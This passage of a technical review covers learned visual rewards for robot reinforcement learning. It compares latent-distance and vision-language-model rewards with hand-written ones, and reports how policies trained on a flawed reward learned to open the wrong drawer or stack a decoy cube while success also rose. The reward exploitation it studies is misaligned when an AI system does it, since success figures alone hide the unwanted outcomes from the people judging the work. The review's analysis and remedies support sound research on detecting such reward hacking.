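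The main test covered ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. For each task, the network learned from 100 videos of a scripted policy, a hand-written program that solves the task. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new policy from camera images for 200,000 steps. The policy's reward was the predicted progress plus a bonus for success, which was set to ten times the largest progress reward in the first 100 attempts. The researchers compared this reward with Meta-World's own dense reward, which people wrote using the simulator's record of the scene.

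In results averaged over eight training runs, policies trained with *TimeRewarder* succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten tasks, and they also outperformed policies trained on the hand-written reward on nine tasks. *TimeRewarder* suggests that the hand-written formulas give too little information about progress before the gripper touches the object, while the videos show every stage of the approach.

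This result depends on the success bonus. Without it, agents trained on the learned reward never succeeded in 200,000 steps, although they began to complete parts of the tasks. The result suggests that predicted progress plus a success detector can beat Meta-World's dense reward within a short training budget. The researchers think a person or a vision-language model could supply the success signal. Another option is the classifier in *GORDON*, which triggers a bonus only when its estimated probability of success passes a threshold chosen on held-out data.

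Meta-World's rewards may also be easier to beat than a well-tuned formula for a single task. The benchmark has had two sets of hand-written rewards on very different scales, so beating one set with one learning algorithm is weak evidence of beating the best reward a person could write. *TimeRewarder*'s success is also not evidence for latent distance, since VIP's latent-distance reward did worse even with the same success bonus.

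For each of three tasks, the researchers filmed people doing a real-world version 20 times with a fixed camera and 20 times from varying viewpoints. Rewards trained on only 20 human videos or only one Meta-World video led to low success rates, but training on all 21 videos together raised success substantially. The human videos could therefore replace most of the simulated ones, but the network still needed at least one example from the agent's own environment. Adding 20 human videos to 100 Meta-World videos sped up learning slightly and left the final success rate about the same.

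Predicting the time remaining from a single frame is unreliable when a task revisits the same view. Suppose a hand passes the same point twice, four steps before the end as it reaches to open a drawer and one step before the end as it withdraws. The two frames look the same, so the network learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps. The agent then gets too much credit for the earlier frame and too little for the later one. As with other states that look alike, the network could distinguish the two visits if it also saw recent frames.

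### Large differences between tasks

Other recent work on Meta-World reports visual rewards that match or beat the hand-written dense rewards. *MARVL* (2026) uses a reward based on a vision-language model and tests it on eight tasks. It matches the hand-written reward at pressing a button and closing a window, and beats it at pushing an object and opening a door. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to a latent-distance reward. It generates a video of the goal and rewards the agent according to how similar the latent of its recent video is to the latent of the goal video. On a bin-picking task, its policy completed the grasp in fewer steps than one trained on the dense reward. The paper also reports results as total dense reward, which can rise without the robot finishing more tasks.

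*MVR* (2026) adds a visual score, based on videos from several viewpoints, to the environment's reward. One experiment removed the dense reward and kept only the visual score and a success signal. Average success was about the same as with the dense reward alone, but the results for individual tasks were very different. The table gives success rates for four of these tasks, averaged over five training runs.

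| Task | Dense reward | Dense reward and visual score | Success signal and visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Push past a wall | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Close a faucet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push back | 60% | 50% | 0% |

Removing the dense reward raised success on the hammer task from 20% to 90%, so the hand-written formula was apparently hindering learning. On the push-back task, the policy never succeeded without the dense reward. A team that tested only one of these tasks could have concluded that hand-written rewards help or that they hurt, depending on which task it chose.

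### Partial credit for large robot policies

SRPO scores failed attempts by their latent distance from successful ones. Fei and colleagues compare it with three systems that reward only success (SimpleVLA-RL, RIPT-VLA and RLinf) and with TGRPO, which uses a progress reward designed by hand for each task. The table gives success rates on the simulated LIBERO tasks.

| System | Reward | Policy's input | All tasks | Long tasks |
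|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGRPO | Hand-designed progress | One camera, instruction | 80.7% | 59.2% |
| SimpleVLA-RL | Success only | One camera, instruction | 96.9% | 91.7% |
| RIPT-VLA | Success only | Two cameras, instruction, robot's own state | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| RLinf | Success only | Two cameras, instruction, robot's own state | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| SRPO | Success and latent distance | One camera, instruction | 99.2% | 98.6% |

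SRPO scored highest, with less input than two of its rivals. Fei and colleagues conclude that its reward is also a better signal than hand-designed progress, but the table can't establish this because the underlying policies differ. OpenVLA, a widely used robot policy, scored 76.5% after ordinary imitation training. A modified version that outputs several actions at once, the kind SRPO starts from, scored 91.0% after imitation on the full set of demonstrations. This 14.5-point gap involves no change of reward, and it is most of the 18.5 points separating TGRPO from SRPO. Hand-designed progress even scores well below rewards for success alone in the table, a difference more likely due to the systems than to the rewards.

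In a better-controlled experiment, Fei and colleagues kept the policy fixed and changed only the highest reward a failed attempt could earn, testing limits of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The limit of 0, which rewarded only success, did worst, and 0.8 did best. The limit of 1.0, which let a near miss earn almost as much as a success, did slightly worse than 0.8 but better than the lower limits. This is good evidence that latent distance adds something useful to a success signal.

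Latent distance may mainly speed up training, because success-only training eventually caught up with the version of SRPO that used fixed expert attempts as references. The researchers did not train the same policy on a hand-designed progress reward, so it is unknown how latent distance compares with a good one.

### The costs on each side

A hand-built reward needs measurements and careful design. *Support2Sim* (2026) gives a typical example for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Its dense reward rises through seven stages: approach, alignment, grasp, lift, transport, release and success. Further conditions prevent it from rewarding false progress. For example, closing the gripper earns a reward only when the gripper is near the grasp point and the object is between its fingers, and transport counts only once the object is clear of the surface. Every condition depends on knowing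 where the object and the hand are.

The sparse alternative in *Support2Sim* is a single rule that gives a reward of 1 for success at the final step and 0 otherwise. But the same training setup starts 40% of attempts partway through the task, with the hand above the object, already gripping it, or holding it over the goal. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot someone would have to arrange each starting position.

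A learned reward moves much of the work into collecting data, which may depend on the same measurements as a hand-built reward. Srinivas and colleagues collected demonstrations from policies that used coordinates, and *TimeRewarder*'s videos came from programs that could already do the task. In both cases, the researchers used a solution to the task to produce a reward for learning it. This makes sense for an experiment, or when a different robot will use the reward, but it saves little work if the only aim is to solve that task in that simulator. Training the encoder on human videos avoids this problem but increases the difference between its training data and the images it receives from the robot.

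Moving the camera doesn't change a coordinate-based reward, but it can change every latent. *VIP* found that some kitchen tasks were harder from certain camera views. Using several views, as *MVR* does, can reduce the risk that an arm hides the object, but it requires installing more cameras and processing more images.

Computing a straight-line distance takes a few arithmetic operations. Training the planning network took about a day and a half on one graphics card. Then, during the five-segment arm's 100 million steps of practice, the simulator had to render camera images and the encoder had to process them just to compute the reward. *TimeRewarder* trains on about a million pairs of frames for each task before the agent starts to practise. SRPO avoids training a new encoder, but it has to run a large video model on whole attempts. Fei and colleagues reduced that model's numerical precision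 and moved models out of the graphics cards' memory when they weren't in use.

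## Whether a higher learned reward means more task success

Saying that a learned reward tracks task success can mean three things. The weakest is that successes score higher than failures in a set of recorded attempts. A stronger claim is that a policy trained to raise the reward succeeds more often. The strongest adds that this training doesn't make unwanted outcomes, such as opening the wrong drawer, more common. The weakest claim is the easiest to test because it requires no policy training, but it doesn't guarantee either of the other two.

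### Agreement on recorded attempts

Srinivas and colleagues stated in 2018 that the rewards from their planning network correlate with task success. Their better evidence is that agents trained on rewards from the network's encoder reached far more goals than agents trained on the alternatives. This supports the second claim, at least for simulated robots moving around obstacles like those in the demonstrations.

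Zakka and colleagues plotted XIRL's reward over selected successful and failed attempts. A few chosen curves can show that a reward is plausible, but not how often it is wrong. The error rate matters for XIRL because its encoder learned only from successes and, as they acknowledge, has to generalise to situations that an agent meets only while it is still learning.

Ma and colleagues compared VIP's reward with the kitchen tasks' hand-built reward at every step of their planner's attempts from the easy starts. On 8 of the 12 tasks, the two rewards were highly correlated from at least one of the three camera positions, with R² as high as 0.95. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to the other. These attempts test VIP's reward better than demonstrations would, because the planner chose its actions to raise that reward and many attempts failed.

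However, "at least one camera" is a lenient standard. If each camera position had an independent 30% chance of giving a high correlation, about 8 of 12 tasks would meet it. The hand-built reward also differs from task success. It combines the pose errors of the object and the arm with bonuses for approaching the object and for getting it nearly into place, so a learned reward can correlate with it partly because the encoder tracks the arm.

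The highest agreement figures come from SRPO. Fei and colleagues used three distance measures to score 700 successful and 300 failed attempts from simulation and real robots. The first two rows of the table below use only the successes and measure how steadily the score rises over time. The other three rows measure how well the scores separate successes from failures. Higher is better in every row.

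| Measure | Pixel distance | ImageBind | V-JEPA 2 (used in SRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with time | 0.125 | 0.957 | 0.998 |
| Monotonicity | 0.498 | 0.837 | 0.992 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.274 | 0.356 | 0.615 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.548 | 0.408 | 0.572 |
| Standardised mean difference | 2.1 | 18.1 | 188.8 |

The researchers selected these attempts, choosing successes that moved steadily towards the goal, so a frame counter would get a perfect score in the first two rows without any information about the scene. The standardised difference of 189 also suggests that the chosen failures were easy to tell from the successes. ImageBind's distances had a high rank correlation of 0.957, but the policy trained on them levelled off at about 85% success.

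Near misses are a harder test for a learned reward. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on first-person kitchen videos to estimate how far along an image is between a starting image and a goal image. The network predicts progress directly instead of measuring a latent distance. For each of four tasks on a real robot arm, they recorded 20 successes and 20 failures. In some failures the gripper missed a drawer handle by a few centimetres, and in others it stopped after pushing a block halfway.

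In the plotted block-pushing attempts, PROGRESSOR separated failure from success more clearly than VIP and R3M, which were retrained on the same kitchen videos. When policies were trained on all 40 recordings with reward-weighted regression, those using PROGRESSOR's rewards succeeded most often on average. Like VIP's results on a real arm, this supports the second claim only weakly, because the robot did not practise.

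### Why a stronger optimiser finds a reward's errors

Suppose a reward scores 99 out of 100 action sequences correctly, but the hundredth leads to a useless position that the encoder places right beside the goal. On recorded attempts, this reward looks almost perfect. A planner that samples 32 sequences and picks the highest-scoring one has a 28% chance of sampling at least one of these misjudged sequences, and it will then choose one of them. With 320 samples, the chance is 96%. The false low-cost regions in LeWM's latent space are such mistakes.

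A reinforcement learner has the same problem. When it finds a high-scoring mistake, training makes that mistake more likely. More search also finds better solutions, so the outcome depends on whether successes or mistakes score highest. An average over recorded attempts is weak evidence of which score highest, because the highest scores may be rare in the recordings.

Ma and colleagues tested this with VIP by letting their planner consider more action sequences at each step. VIP's success rate rose from about 30% with 32 sequences to 44% with a larger number, while R3M and an encoder trained on ordinary photographs often did worse with more search. The planner used the simulator instead of a learned model, so maximising these encoders' rewards must itself have led it away from the task. VIP reduced the average errors for both the arm's pose and the objects, but several of the other encoders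 increased the error in the arm's pose.

This is good evidence that raising VIP's reward raises success in the simulated kitchen, but weaker evidence that VIP's distances are accurate. An encoder trained to fill in missing parts of images from the same human videos also improved with more search, though it remained far behind VIP. The planner also looked only 12 steps ahead. When Verghese and Atkeson let a real robot practise using VIP's reward, the robot got worse at all three of their tasks.

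Average accuracy can also poorly predict which attempts a reward will select. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models that grade a robot's attempt from 1 to 5, given camera images and a written instruction. Each model then picked the highest-scoring of 20 attempts.

| Model | Average error | True score of the attempts it picked |
|---|---|---|
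| Random choice | – | 3.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.97 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 3.98 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.45 | 3.96 |
| Best possible choice | – | 4.56 |

Gemini and Claude had the same average error, but Gemini's picks were barely better than random. RoboReward-8B, a model trained specifically to grade robots, had less than half of Claude's error, but its picks were no better than Claude's. Models that switched their verdict between failure and success when the instruction was reworded tended to pick worse attempts. Across 11 models, this instability had a correlation of 0.88 with the quality lost. A latent distance can vary similarly with the camera angle or the arm's pose in the goal image.

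### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

Testing the strongest of the three claims requires counting particular unwanted outcomes as well as successes. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a simulated arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with the drawer above it already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt was a *wrong-object failure* if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Both measurements came from the simulator, independently of the reward.

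The arm used a *diffusion policy*, a network that generates a short series of movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Its reward came from Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt and a written instruction. In each training run, a policy already trained on demonstrations made 5,040 practice attempts. As a control, the researchers trained other policies using the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

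The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and pulled the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. A team that tracked only success would have seen it rise from 17% to 27% and concluded that the reward was working. The wrong-object failures exclude successes in which the arm also opened the upper drawer. With those included, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and 5.0 with the simulator's measurement.

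The control runs used the same task, starting policy and learning algorithm, so the learned reward caused the difference. Policies trained on Robometer also ended up about as far from the starting policy as those trained on the simulator's measurement, so a larger change in the policy doesn't explain the result. The result held for every threshold between 5 and 40 mm for counting the upper drawer as open.

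The same pattern appeared with a second starting policy and a different cabinet layout. Training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while training on the simulator's measurement slightly reduced wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also matched each test attempt before and after training on Robometer. Of the attempts that had failed without pulling the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures over five runs. Both outcomes had already increased at the first checkpoint and continued to rise, so stopping earlier would have meant fewer wrong-object failures but also fewer successes.

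The problem also appeared on a physical Franka arm. The researchers ran the simulation-trained policies on a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% with the Robometer policies and 10.0% with the policies trained on the simulator's measurement. The two rewards differed by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% with the starting policy to 17.5% with the Robometer policies and 20.0% with those trained on the simulator's measurement.

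### Why accuracy and success both looked good

Robometer would have passed an ordinary accuracy test. On the starting policy's attempts its AUROC was 0.850, which means that a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure hid this because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, and against those the AUROC was 0.914. The overall figure is their weighted average:

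0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

Robometer's scores apparently reflected the action in the instruction but not which drawer it named. Luo and colleagues rescored the same frames with an instruction to open the top drawer, and attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than attempts that opened the top one (0.75 against 0.60). With an instruction to pick up a cup, all the scores were close to zero.

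To explain why success rose anyway, the researchers use a standard result about training with a penalty for departing from the starting policy. If the penalty is b times the KL divergence between the new and old distributions of attempts, the best policy reweights the old attempts as follows:

new share ∝ old share × e^(reward/b).

A smaller b means stronger optimisation. Here is an invented example with b = 0.25, in which every attempt with the same outcome gets the same reward:

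| Outcome | Old share | Reward | e^(reward/b) | Old share × e^(reward/b) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.80 | 24.5 | 4.91 | 58% |
| Wrong object | 10% | 0.75 | 20.1 | 2.01 | 24% |
| Other failure | 70% | 0.20 | 2.2 | 1.56 | 18% |

In this example, successes have the highest reward, yet wrong-object failures become more than twice as common. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts, which is 0.375 here. In the simulated drawer task, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training could therefore make both successes and wrong-object failures more common by replacing attempts that achieved little.

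If wrong-object failures score 0.90 in the example, above successes, the success rate still rises from 20% to 48% with b = 0.25. It falls back to 21% with b = 0.05 and to about 1% with b = 0.02, because almost every attempt goes for the wrong object. Rising success early in training therefore doesn't show that more training on the same reward will help.

Luo and colleagues saw such a collapse in a simpler setup. They froze the policy and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences, each of which makes the policy move in a particular way. In two runs that trained this choice on Robometer's reward, successes fell from 22 of 128 attempts to 8, while wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. Across 26 tests in this setup, some of which used another reward, the rule's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes.

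They also made predictions before training on a second task, in which a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions. When a slightly different red decoy was in that position, the rule predicted more wrong stacks, and they rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes were swapped, the rule predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The prediction for a third arrangement, which mixed red and blue decoys, was also correct.

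### What carries over to latent distances

Robometer and RoboReward-8B are vision-language models, and they mistook which object a written instruction referred to. A goal image is less ambiguous because it shows the middle drawer open and the upper one in its original place, so pulling the upper drawer should increase the distance to the goal. But the increase may be tiny if the encoder's latents barely depend on which drawer has moved.

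Luo and colleagues' closest test of a latent distance used LIV, which encodes images and text as vectors in the same space. Its reward is based on the cosine c of the angle between the vectors for the final frame and the instruction. If the vectors have length 1, their squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2c, so ranking attempts by cosine is the same as ranking them by distance. The main difference from a goal-image reward is that the target vector comes from text.

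The researchers tested LIV only in the simpler setup with a frozen policy. On the stacking task with a blue decoy, wrong-object failures rose and successes fell in all four training runs. In total, successes fell from 81 to 16 of 256 attempts, while wrong stacks rose from 72 to 177. Control runs trained on true success learned the task, but their LIV scores fell as they improved. LIV's reward was therefore steering training away from success. The same four LIV-trained policies showed no clear increase in wrong-object failures when tested with the near-red decoy, and neither did any of the six LIV runs on the drawer task.

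These results show that a reward based on comparing latents can fail on all three claims in one scene without failing in another. They don't show how often this would happen with goal images, or when the whole policy can change.

The reweighting rule applies to any reward, because it depends only on the scores and not on how a model computes them. Verghese and Atkeson's cloth-folding robot, which learned only to match the gripper's position in the goal image, probably exploited an outcome of this kind. The prediction is less exact for ordinary training, because the formula assumes a KL penalty and can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur. A policy that keeps learning also finds new behaviours.

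### Checking a reward before training on it

A designer can apply the same rule to the starting policy's attempts before any training. The designer labels the outcome of each attempt, then compares the average reward of the unwanted outcome with the average reward of the attempts it could replace. Those are all the attempts on the drawer task, but only the successful stacks on the stacking task, where the policy mainly chooses between two cubes.

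Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this check, few enough for a person to label from video without a simulator, whereas one training run took 5,040. The prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it before training. The check also worked on videos of the physical robot, where the starting policy's wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its attempts.

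However, the check covers only failures that someone has thought to define and that the starting policy already produces. An untrained policy might never reach the misleading arm pose that a trained one later exploits, in which case checking its attempts would not reveal the problem. Repeating the check during training would help but would require more labelling.

### Adding a true success signal

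SRPO never scores a failure above a real success, but some failures can still become more common. If success in the example above earned 1, as it does in SRPO, instead of 0.80, the new shares would be 75% successes, 14% wrong-object failures and 11% other failures. Wrong-object failures would still rise from 10% because they score above the average. Stronger optimisation would eventually remove them. Using the latent distance only for potential-based shaping would also avoid this problem at the optimum.

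Fei and colleagues report a final success rate of 99.2% in their simulated tasks, so wrong-object failures were rare, if there were any. But a success rate doesn't measure whether the robot disturbed other objects in successful attempts, so even this result supports only the second claim.

A learned success detector offers less protection than a true success signal. Robometer's developers recommend ending an attempt once the model estimates a probability of success above 0.6. On drawer attempts from the simpler setup, the estimate crossed this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes, so training with this recipe did not improve the wrong-drawer problem.

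Luo and colleagues got much better results from a small classifier trained on 384 attempts with correct labels from the simulator. As the only reward, it raised success by 15.8 points from the second starting policy without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added no measurable benefit. The classifier's training data included attempts by policies optimised for a learned reward, which may have helped it recognise the mistakes that such training encourages. But it works for only one task and needs the kind of labels that a general-purpose reward is supposed to make unnecessary.

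### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues also repaired Robometer's reward without labels. After each attempt, their program returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place in the simulator, rendered the eight frames again, and gave the new frames to Robometer. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed no drawer opening.

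On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the wrong-object failure rate by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's measurement. On the physical arm, the resulting policies pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, less than half as often as the original Robometer policies. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82%, and there were no wrong stacks.

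Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. Training with a simpler rule, which withheld the reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm, cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The starting policy had moved another drawer by at least 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes.

The same repair could work with a latent-distance reward, since the repair changes only the model's input images. It needs a simulator that can restore each scene, and someone has to specify which objects the task involves, because a goal image doesn't show which ones matter. It also leaves the robot where the attempt ended, so a robot could still earn reward by copying the arm's pose in the goal image.

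### Updating the reward while the agent learns

PROGRESSOR uses another remedy, which lowers the reward for scenes that only the learning agent produces. The basic reward is

r = μ − 0.4H,

where μ is the predicted progress and H is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. While the agent practises, the network continues to train on expert videos with their correct progress values. It also trains on the agent's own images, using 0.9 times its current estimate as the target.

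Suppose a misleading scene that never appears in the expert videos has an estimated progress of 0.80. Its target is first 0.72, then 0.65, and keeps falling if the scene keeps appearing. If a scene appears equally often in both sets and the two targets carry equal weight, its estimate settles at about 0.91 of the expert's value. The agent can therefore keep most of the reward for behaving like the expert while losing the reward for scenes that only look promising. This method requires expert videos of the task but no failure labels.

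Ayalew and colleagues tested PROGRESSOR on six simulated Meta-World tasks, with five training runs each. It learned considerably better with the updates than without them, especially when opening a door and using a hammer. A time-contrastive encoder that stayed fixed failed on every task, but this is weaker evidence that the updates help, because the encoder also differs from PROGRESSOR in other ways.

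The updates can also penalise good behaviour. On a reaching task, the agent soon learned to succeed, but its return under the environment's own reward later fell, more so with the updates than without them. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the updates kept lowering the reward for attempts that already resembled the expert's. Because PROGRESSOR's scoring changes during training, the same behaviour can score lower later, so it is impossible to tell from the learned reward alone whether the agent is getting worse.
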